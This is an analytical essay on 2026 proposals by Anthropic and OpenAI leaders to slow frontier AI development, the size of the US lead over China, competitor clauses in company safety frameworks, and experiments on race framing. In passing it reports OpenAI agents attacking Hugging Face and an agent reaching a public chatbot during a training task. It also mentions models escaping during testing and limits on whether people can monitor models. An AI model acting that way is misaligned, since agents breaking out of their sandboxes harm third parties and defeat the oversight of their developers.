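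Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They called for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence could become, which could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the focus would be on whether people could still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman gave no figures for the limits or the length of any delay.

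They argue that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. They don't mention China or chips, but they call advanced AI vital to countries' security and competitiveness, and say developers must continue to compete "commercially and nationally". The Business Times reports that OpenAI also supports the three export bills.

Altman and Brockman would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so better models score lower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company could therefore make a model more dangerous by having it reason for longer, without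 crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone. OpenAI would also use other evaluations, and how well the thresholds worked would depend heavily on which ones.

Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather "never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. Their commitment, like Amodei's conditional promise to stop, does not specify what probability of losing control they would tolerate.

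### What the companies held back, and who can check

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused the training of one of the models involved while it strengthened the isolated environment. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, links that pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

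Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said the delay of at least six weeks was meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

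Anthropic also adopted a small version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it may still use it for safety research. The company had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and security, and planned to move more than 100 others, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

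Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus, filed in late October. It told investors that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen protection against the theft of model weights and intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Investors can sue a company for misleading them in a prospectus, so the filing is better evidence of the delay than an essay would be. The October date also makes it less likely that Anthropic missed a deadline in November and then described the delay as restraint, as one critic suggested on X.

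The prospectus is weaker evidence of why Anthropic delayed. Amodei said the time would go towards alignment as well as preventing theft, but NDTV's account of the filing mentions only theft prevention. A company that cared only about profit would also want to stop thieves from taking its most valuable asset. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

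Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on thezvi, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would do nothing on its own to pace its development except accept embedded evaluators. The article also says that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if this plan fails. Amodei wants Congress to slow this use of AI to build AI. An earlier draft of the prospectus called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models necessary to compete, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A legal limit on all developers would therefore let Anthropic slow down without falling behind the rivals it told investors it must keep up with.

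Outsiders would find the 14-day rule especially hard to check. They'd need to know when training ended, which models Anthropic counts as advancing the frontier, and what its researchers did with them in the following two weeks. Embedded evaluators could in principle find out, but Mowshowitz says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access that employees have, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

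Evaluators may also see evidence that the public can't. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up came from AI doing AI research. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. OpenAI published its perplexity scores over time as a step towards a common measure, but InfoCom reports that they come from the company's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them.

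### The lead as a budget of time

If the United States can slow down only while it stays ahead of China, its lead limits how long it can slow down. In December, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published an analysis of how long that lead is and how quickly different kinds of slowdown would use it up.

The analysis puts China about six to seven months behind the United States. Its main source is the research group Epoch AI, which finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The writer therefore estimates that the true lead is about two months longer than release dates suggest.

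Part of China's progress depends on American progress. Chinese developers distil American models, copy methods that American companies have already proved, and buy training data for much less a few months after it first goes on sale. The article calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist rides close behind another to save energy. Without drafting, ChinaTalk estimates, China would be about 13 to 14 months behind.

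That figure relies on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which in the past would have given them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation lets the Chinese companies make up 6.5 of those months. That leaves 6.5 months, close to the seven that Epoch measured. The agreement is encouraging, but evidence on distillation is scarce. The article's own adjustments also point to a longer lead without drafting. Epoch's seven months, plus two for unreleased models and 6.5 for distillation, add up to 15.5 months, not counting the other kinds of drafting.

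Amodei's own figure is close to these. According to Freedom Bunker, he wrote in his November essay that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The table shows how much of each lead a six-week delay would use up if it stopped all American progress while Chinese progress continued at its usual speed.

| Estimate of the American lead | Length | Share used up by six weeks |
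|---|---|---|
| Amodei's usual maximum, November 2026 | 6–12 months | 12–23% |
| Epoch AI's average | about 7 months | 20% |
| Epoch's average plus two months for unreleased models | about 9 months | 15% |
| ChinaTalk's estimate without drafting | 13–14 months | 10–11% |
| Anthropic's hoped-for lead, May 2026 | 12–24 months | 6–12% |

Anthropic's actual delay would shorten the United States' lead by much less, because only one company postponed pretraining and it continued its other research. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used a model of AI progress to estimate that such a delay would push back dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Two to three days is about 1 per cent of a seven-month lead.

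The delay could matter much more in the race between American companies. Amodei said these companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic released its most powerful models on 9 November, before it paused general releases.

A legal waiting period would have a larger effect. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day rule, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months, which would use up half to about 70 per cent of a seven-month lead if China lost no time. Anthropic's 14-day rule, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay the first milestone by about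 two weeks and the second by about four. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

### Restricting computing power or holding back releases

The effect on the lead also depends on what the United States slows down. ChinaTalk examines both limiting the inputs to AI development and holding back finished models.

Limits on inputs, such as computing power or the use of AI in research, slow the growth of capabilities directly. They shorten the lead less than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. The Institute for Progress's figures illustrate this. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.25. If American companies halved the computing power they used for development, their lead before drafting would fall from 13 months to 9.75. If drafting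 still gave China 6.5 months, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to about 3.25. Cutting computing power to a quarter would eliminate the lead.

China would probably gain less from drafting if American companies had less progress to copy. If drafting let China close half of the lead instead of a fixed 6.5 months, the United States would still be 3.25 months ahead after cutting its computing power to a quarter. The article concludes that such restrictions would eliminate a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

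Holding back finished models is different because it would also delay Chinese companies. If American companies tested each new model for six more months before release, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to distil it or learn from it. If following American models now saves them about six months, the delay would set them back roughly as much as it set back American public releases, and the true gap might stay the same or even widen.

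But a release delay doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. A company could use an unreleased model to build the next one, and the model could still escape during testing. Release delays give testers more time to prevent misuse by customers, while limits on computing power or research do more to address recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has tried a little of both, by pausing general releases and delaying pretraining.

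Holding models back would do less to protect the American lead if Chinese companies no longer learned much from released ones. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects attackers to find ways round them. ChinaTalk doubts that these defences will be enough. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but users can still see the code it writes and the actions it takes, and rivals can train on those. Coding is also where China appears to have learned most from released models and where it is closest to the United States. A short lead in coding would be especially worrying because most AI research is software work.

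Even the more generous estimates of the American lead are not easily long enough for the extra time Amodei asked for in September. If China kept its pace, a seven-month lead would run out well before "an extra year or two" had passed. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped to secure would be just long enough, but the United States would have no lead left if it used all of them. His plan therefore requires China to slow down as well, whether because of export controls, because it has less American work to copy, or because it agrees to.

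### Objections from Washington, Beijing and the industry

President Trump rejected the September proposal. He said the United States had to keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. This race framing leaves out the possibility of slowing down a little and still winning. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that if Amodei truly believed AI could end humanity, he had no business running Anthropic.

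Trump did accept some outside oversight. The Associated Press reported that he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on 29 September, and Amodei wrote that it advocated steps similar to embedding evaluators. A company can admit an auditor without slowing down, so the accord was consistent with Trump's refusal.

In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. He objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how a small advantage in models would become military domination. Factories, energy, alliances and logistics matter too, and AI powerful enough to outweigh them all might not stay under American control. Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen doesn't show that a small advantage would be enough, because he imagined a gap of three years, three to six times the lead he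 now describes.

The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times called the September essay an attempt to curb Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and preserve American hegemony. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the article. The accusation has some basis, since Amodei wants to deny China chips while asking it to cooperate on safety. Beijing could reasonably suspect that the United States would use the time gained to extend its lead. But the speed limit Amodei proposed in November counts against the accusation, because it would bind only American companies.

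Critics in the American industry also suspect self-interest. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argued that large developers can afford many lawyers and would write rules that keep newcomers out. He added that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Mark Zuckerberg said companies should police themselves without a "cartel". After the release of the Chinese open model Kimi K3, OpenAI's head of strategic foresight, Dean Ball, said such models could undermine the business of the leading laboratories, according to Inc. Russia. That would give those laboratories a commercial reason to want rules that burden open models. Altman acknowledged that some people might be using real risks, knowingly or not, to argue for concentrating control.

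This objection fits some of the proposals better than others. Large companies can more easily afford compulsory tests and audits. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mainly restrict the leaders, and could give a smaller company time to catch up. It could still help Anthropic if a rival were ahead, because the rival would have to wait.

Other critics think the steps are far too small. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Amodei has offered to slow down to 85. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. Fourteen days for each would total 12 weeks.

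Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and Beijing seemed determined to race to superintelligence, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. He wants a much longer delay than Amodei does, but he too would limit it if China refused to join.

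The two governments have only begun to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in a footnote to his November essay. Axios reported that the two countries had also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune. A hotline could help keep an accident from becoming a confrontation, but it would not let either country verify that the other had slowed down.

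## How can the effect of the framing be told apart from other causes?

Between 2023 and 2026, several frontier developers wrote rules that let them relax their precautions when rivals are careless, and talk of a race with China increased over the same years. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) links national-security arguments to weakened risk thresholds for AI. But two trends can coincide without one causing the other, so the claim to test is that developers would have stated stricter limits if nobody had made the race argument.

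Measuring the framing's effect requires comparing the limits that companies published with the limits they would have published without the framing, which nobody can observe. The framing could have affected a company that kept the same limit for three years, if it would otherwise have tightened that limit. A company might also loosen its limit for reasons unrelated to China.

Any effect of the race framing, which is an argument, has to be separated from the effect of China's actual progress. A company that tested Chinese models and concluded that a rival was close would be responding to evidence, even if no politician had ever mentioned a race. The effect in question is a change in the company's own limit on the risk it says it will accept, so changes in the law don't count.

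### Other reasons to loosen a limit

At least four things besides the framing could have led companies to loosen their limits. A developer that waits can lose customers, staff and investors to an American rival. After January 2025, a company with strict rules had little reason to expect that the US government would make its competitors adopt similar ones. A company that had promised to release only models it could show to be safe might have found that no test could show this. Companies also set their first thresholds before they had much experience with dangerous models, and they may have learned since then that some were set at the wrong level.

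Each explanation leads to somewhat different expectations about the record.

| Explanation | When limits should loosen | What the new rules should look like | Who should loosen most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race framing | After Chinese advances, or as talk of China grows | Exceptions for Chinese rivals, or reasons that mention them | Companies that talk most about China |
| Competition among American companies | After American rivals' releases, or as investors demand growth | Exceptions for any competitor | Companies with the closest commercial rivals |
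| Administration hostile to regulation | After Trump's election | Less reliance on future laws | Companies that most need Washington's favour |
| Difficulty of proving safety | As models approach the thresholds | Judgement in place of firm tests | Companies with the most capable models |
| Badly drawn thresholds | After companies have used their first rules | Some limits looser and others tighter | Companies that wrote rules earliest |

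The framing can also affect companies indirectly, through politics. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. According to Transformer, it opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". If campaigns like this made the government less willing to regulate, and companies then loosened their own rules because their rivals faced no legal limits, it would be wrong to attribute the whole change to an administration hostile to regulation. But an administration that wanted lighter rules anyway might have adopted the China argument because it was useful.

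### The reasons companies give

The reasons Anthropic and OpenAI have given for their revisions mostly fit causes other than the framing. Anthropic said it dropped its pledge to pause because tests were ambiguous, the politics were hostile, the requirements were too hard for one company to meet, and it feared losing ground to careless rivals of any nationality. OpenAI said its old method of rating models was flawed.

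The revisions give some support to the idea that companies were correcting early mistakes, because not every change loosened the rules. Anthropic's 2026 policy made its protections against known biological weapons less dependent on rivals, but greatly weakened the general duty to pause. A company that only wanted permission to take more risk would have had no reason to tighten anything, except perhaps to make the rest of the revision easier to defend.

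Stated reasons are weak evidence of motive. A company with several true reasons for a decision can publish the one that sounds best, and "our tests are ambiguous" sounds better than "we were losing customers". The people who made the decision may also have had different reasons, which a single announcement can hide. One director may have voted for a change because of Google and another because of DeepSeek.

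The audience affects which reasons a company gives. In Washington, mentioning China helps. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy and national security professionals and surveyed nearly 500. Views on China varied widely, but many participants saw a degree of "hawkflation" or "groupthink" in their field, and about a quarter of those surveyed described professional pressure. Cerny and Truex did not study AI executives, but executives who lobby these officials have a similar incentive to sound tough on China.

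A company may exaggerate its fear of China when it writes to the White House and play it down in a safety framework, which foreign regulators and customers also read. Anthropic did not mention China when it explained the rewrite of its safety framework. That omission is still some evidence, because the company discusses China freely elsewhere.

Stated reasons deserve more weight when misstating them is risky. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that pauses could leave it behind its competitors, which is good evidence that the company feels commercial pressure. But a prospectus lists dangers to the business without ranking the motives behind a safety policy, so the warning can't show that this pressure mattered more than fear of China.

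### Did limits loosen after DeepSeek R1?

DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 is the obvious test, because it convinced many Americans that China was closer to the US in AI than they had thought. If the race framing led companies to loosen their limits on risk, they should have loosened some of them soon afterwards.

This test cannot easily separate the effect of R1 from that of the change of administration because, as Transformer points out, Trump took office and revoked Biden's AI order on the day R1 was released. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, linked the two events, saying R1 showed that Trump was right to rescind an order that had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

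Anthropic added its broad exception for careless rivals on 15 October 2024, three months before R1 was released and three weeks before the presidential election, so neither event can explain that change. Google DeepMind and Meta published their provisions in February 2025, weeks after R1, but both had promised in Seoul to have frameworks ready for the Paris summit that month. They could have added a paragraph in response to R1, but they probably wrote most of the text before it came out.

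OpenAI's competitor clause is the best candidate for an effect of DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI added the clause to its 2023 framework on 15 April 2025, 12 weeks after R1's release. In between, it had told the White House that R1 showed the American lead was narrow. But by April, Anthropic had had a similar clause for six months, and Google and Meta had just published theirs. OpenAI could have been responding to DeepSeek, to the new administration or to its American competitors' clauses.

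The timing of Anthropic's policy changes is evidence against a quick effect from DeepSeek's release of R1. Amodei published an essay about DeepSeek within days, but when Anthropic revised its policy at the end of March, the new version still included the promise to hold back dangerous models. Anthropic dropped the promise 13 months after the release. The release may have had a delayed effect, but if the explanation allows for any length of delay, the timing can't count against it.

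The framing is also older than the rules. In a text in the record of an April 2025 House hearing, the AI Now Institute (2025) said it had pointed to talk of an "AI arms race" in 2019. It said such talk had since grown from "a sporadic talking point" into an established position in government, the military and industry, and had affected policy on antitrust, data privacy and state support for AI. The race argument was therefore already familiar when Anthropic made its strictest promise in 2023. The argument did not prevent that promise, although greater emphasis on it may later have helped to weaken the promise.

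### Do the loosened rules mention China?

None of the provisions that take account of rivals names China, and only Anthropic's abandoned emergency exception mentioned a state. This wording fits commercial competition, or a general worry about careless developers, better than it fits a race between two countries.

The absence of China from the companies' rules is only weak evidence against the framing as the main cause of the loosening, since a lawyer would probably choose general wording whatever the company had in mind. Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance that at least one company would name China if the framing was the main cause, and a 5 per cent chance if it was not. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the framing was the main cause would lower that to 42 per cent after finding that no company had named China. These numbers are invented, but any plausible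 ones would give a similarly small change.

The conditions in the rules are more informative than the absence of China's name. A company that had loosened its rules to stop an authoritarian state from winning would presumably want to know how close that state was. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's conditions concern how careful or how close any competitor is, and they would make sense even if China had no AI industry.

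### Do companies that talk most about China have the loosest limits?

In comments to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI mentioned China far more often than Anthropic did, and Google mentioned it least. If the framing loosened limits, one might expect OpenAI to give itself the most room to respond to rivals, and Google to give itself the least.

The developers that wrote less about China tended to keep more discretion. OpenAI attached several conditions to its clause about competitors, while Google DeepMind attached none to its statement that its safeguards might depend on other developers. Google therefore kept the most discretion, though it wrote the least about China.

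The framing explanation fits Meta better. Meta used the race with China to defend open models, and a rival's release can make Meta's strictest limit easier to meet. But Meta had been giving its models away before R1, and a company that does so has reasons apart from the race to compare them with what people can already download.

Anthropic is hard to place because it used the framing less than OpenAI in its comments, but Amodei relies on it heavily in his essays. Ranking companies by their leaders' essays instead of their lobbying would put Anthropic near the top. That would make the framing explanation look stronger, because Anthropic also moved from the strictest promise to one that depends heavily on competitors.

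Mistral AI, a French company with no American lead to defend, provides another comparison. It signed the European code of practice, which exempts models from its security protections if they are weaker than models anyone can already download. So the European drafters also made some allowance for marginal risk, although they were not trying to keep America ahead of China. They may have had Europe's own competitiveness in mind, and Mistral's signature does not show what limit the company would have set by itself. But the code shows that people can favor this kind of exception for reasons other than the American race framing.

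Five companies are too few to support much confidence. Even two unrelated rankings of three companies would match perfectly one time in six. The companies also read and copy one another's frameworks, and a company can be strict about biological weapons but vague about loss of control. The comparison is mainly useful as evidence against the simple idea that companies that talk more about China have looser rules.

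### Caution grew while the framing stayed

The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) contrasts two stories about AI. In one, AI is a dangerous technology that should be developed more slowly and controlled through global cooperation. In the other, the United States should accelerate alone to beat China. The paper describes it as odd that many of the leading players "want to believe both at the same time". Amodei's plan to use part of a lead for safety shows that a person can hold both beliefs consistently, but he still has to decide how much of the lead to use.

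In 2026 Amodei and Altman both proposed slowing down, though both still wanted the United States to stay ahead. If the framing had determined how much caution they would support, their positions should not have changed that much. Something else must have changed their minds, or at least what they were willing to say.

In the Council on Foreign Relations article *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin suggests three causes of the wider shift in opinion. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic had reported that users in unnamed countries had tried to use its models for research that could help build biological weapons. Scientists' warnings had also accumulated while more people saw for themselves how powerful AI was. None of these causes concerned China's progress, so a growing sense of danger could apparently increase caution even while the race argument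 continued.

This is good evidence that the framing alone doesn't decide how careful developers are, but much weaker evidence that the framing has no effect. Other pressures could make developers more careful overall even if the framing still reduced their caution. Amodei gives the danger of authoritarian states building AI first as one of his reasons for opposing a pause, so he might have asked for a longer slowdown if he had worried less about China.

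Martin also describes commercial pressures that would exist without China. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would slow down only if it knew the other would not take advantage. Both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week after their leaders called for restraint. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering, which suggests that the pressure could be resisted. Martin finds a "collective fatalism" in the industry too, a belief that if someone can invent a technology, someone eventually will. A person who believes this will see little point in an indefinite pause, whether or not the next inventor is in China.

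The change of direction in 2026 was also mostly about speed. Anthropic delayed training a model and paused general releases, but it did not restore the pledge it had dropped in February. Leaders can become more cautious in practice without committing to accept less risk in future.

### Experiments on race language

An experiment can avoid many of these problems by randomly choosing who hears the race argument. The experiments below tested members of the public, state legislators and readers of an internet forum. None tested the people who set limits at frontier developers, and none measured how high a chance of catastrophe people would accept.

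GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, comes closest to addressing this question. Some respondents read an article saying that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoting a senior national security official. Others read one saying that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoting either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking. A control group read no article. Respondents then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI. They were also asked whether it should cooperate with China, for example by agreeing on common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

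The article about staying ahead of China made little difference to either answer. Musk's warning lowered agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, while Hawking's appeal to common humanity had little effect. People's answers on the two policies were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so they did not see the policies as opposites.

These results are weak evidence about the race framing because everyone, including the control group, had first read that "an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. The experiment therefore measured how adding an argument for winning affected people who had just read that there was a race. The question about cooperation also combined safety standards with joint research, so the answers can't show what people thought of safety standards alone.

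In an experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) of Purdue University emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI in late 2021. Each email contained a story, expert information or only a description of the organisation that sent it. The stories and the expert information concerned either technological competition or ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial-recognition error.

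Compared with the plain description, stories increased legislators' engagement by 34 per cent and expert information by 28 per cent. Emails about competition did no better than emails about ethics. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that ethical arguments were equally engaging regardless of party. Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar, so the experiment measured attention, and a legislator who clicked on a story about China might still vote for a strict safety law.

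*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a much smaller test on people who are more likely to know about AI risk. Its 42 participants came from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where AI safety is a common topic. About half first imagined being an American president who learns that China has made an AI breakthrough. Everyone then estimated how likely the two countries were to cooperate in each of four ways. Imagining the crisis may have made people more optimistic about cooperation, the opposite of what critics of race talk would expect. But with about 21 people in each group, one or two unusual answers could produce such a difference, and people can expect cooperation without supporting it.

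For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online, 44 per cent of them from South Africa. Each played a company in a race against one other player. In every round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. The player who had gone furthest when the game ended won a prize. But unsafe choices raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

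The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Behaviour did not differ significantly between the groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. When two players were level and one had just played safe, the odds that this player would switch to Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. A player who would otherwise switch half the time would then switch about 65 per cent of the time. Players who were ahead also tended to take fewer risks, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

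Every player in this game had a rival, and the instructions did not mention China, so the experiment can't separate the race framing from competition in general. The player who took the risk also bore the danger, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm people who had no say. The researchers warn that the patterns are associations, which do not show that one player's choice caused the other's. If players were responding to their rivals, the patterns suggest that a competitor of any nationality could tempt a developer to cut corners.

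*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) randomly varied the proposals shown to people in seven countries, including whether a rule put safety or innovation first. Respondents generally preferred safety, but the main hypotheses were about the features of the rules, not exposure to race language.

Ordinary polls can add some context, but comparing them can't measure the effect of the framing because the pollsters asked different people different questions. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most of the 2,702 voters it surveyed in April 2026 would choose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of Americans call it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of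 Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports a similar view among 2,000 people. These findings don't contradict each other, since someone can value American leadership and still think safety matters more.

### Evidence that would settle more

A better experiment would give AI developers' staff the same description of a new model and its safeguards, and ask whether they would release it and what chance of catastrophe they would accept. One group would also read that a Chinese company was about to release a similar model, a second would read the same about an American company, and a third would read nothing about a rival. Comparing the first two groups' answers would show whether the rival's nationality mattered. If 30 per cent of one group approved the release and 45 per cent of another did, researchers would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80 per cent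 chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many people with a say in such decisions, so several would have to take part.

Internal records could show how developers made real decisions. Dated drafts of OpenAI's 2025 framework would be especially useful. If the competitor clause was already in a draft from December 2024, R1 could not have caused it. If someone added it in February with a comment about DeepSeek, the case for an effect would be much stronger. Board minutes might show which rivals Anthropic's directors discussed before they approved the 2026 rewrite, though minutes are usually brief and lawyers may edit them. Unredacted Risk Reports would help with later decisions, because whenever Anthropic uses competitors' behaviour to justify going ahead, it has to compare itself with them in the report.

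Outsiders could see a change in a company's tolerance for risk if the company kept a numerical limit over several years. Suppose it promised not to release any model with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing mass deaths, then raised the limit to 3 per cent after a Chinese release without changing how it estimated risk. Outsiders would know when it had become willing to accept more danger, but to judge why, they would also need to know what its executives believed about China. If the executives thought China was a month behind when the best evidence pointed to seven months, an exaggerated story about the race would probably be part of the explanation. If they had estimated the gap correctly, they might have raised the limit even if nobody had talked of a race.
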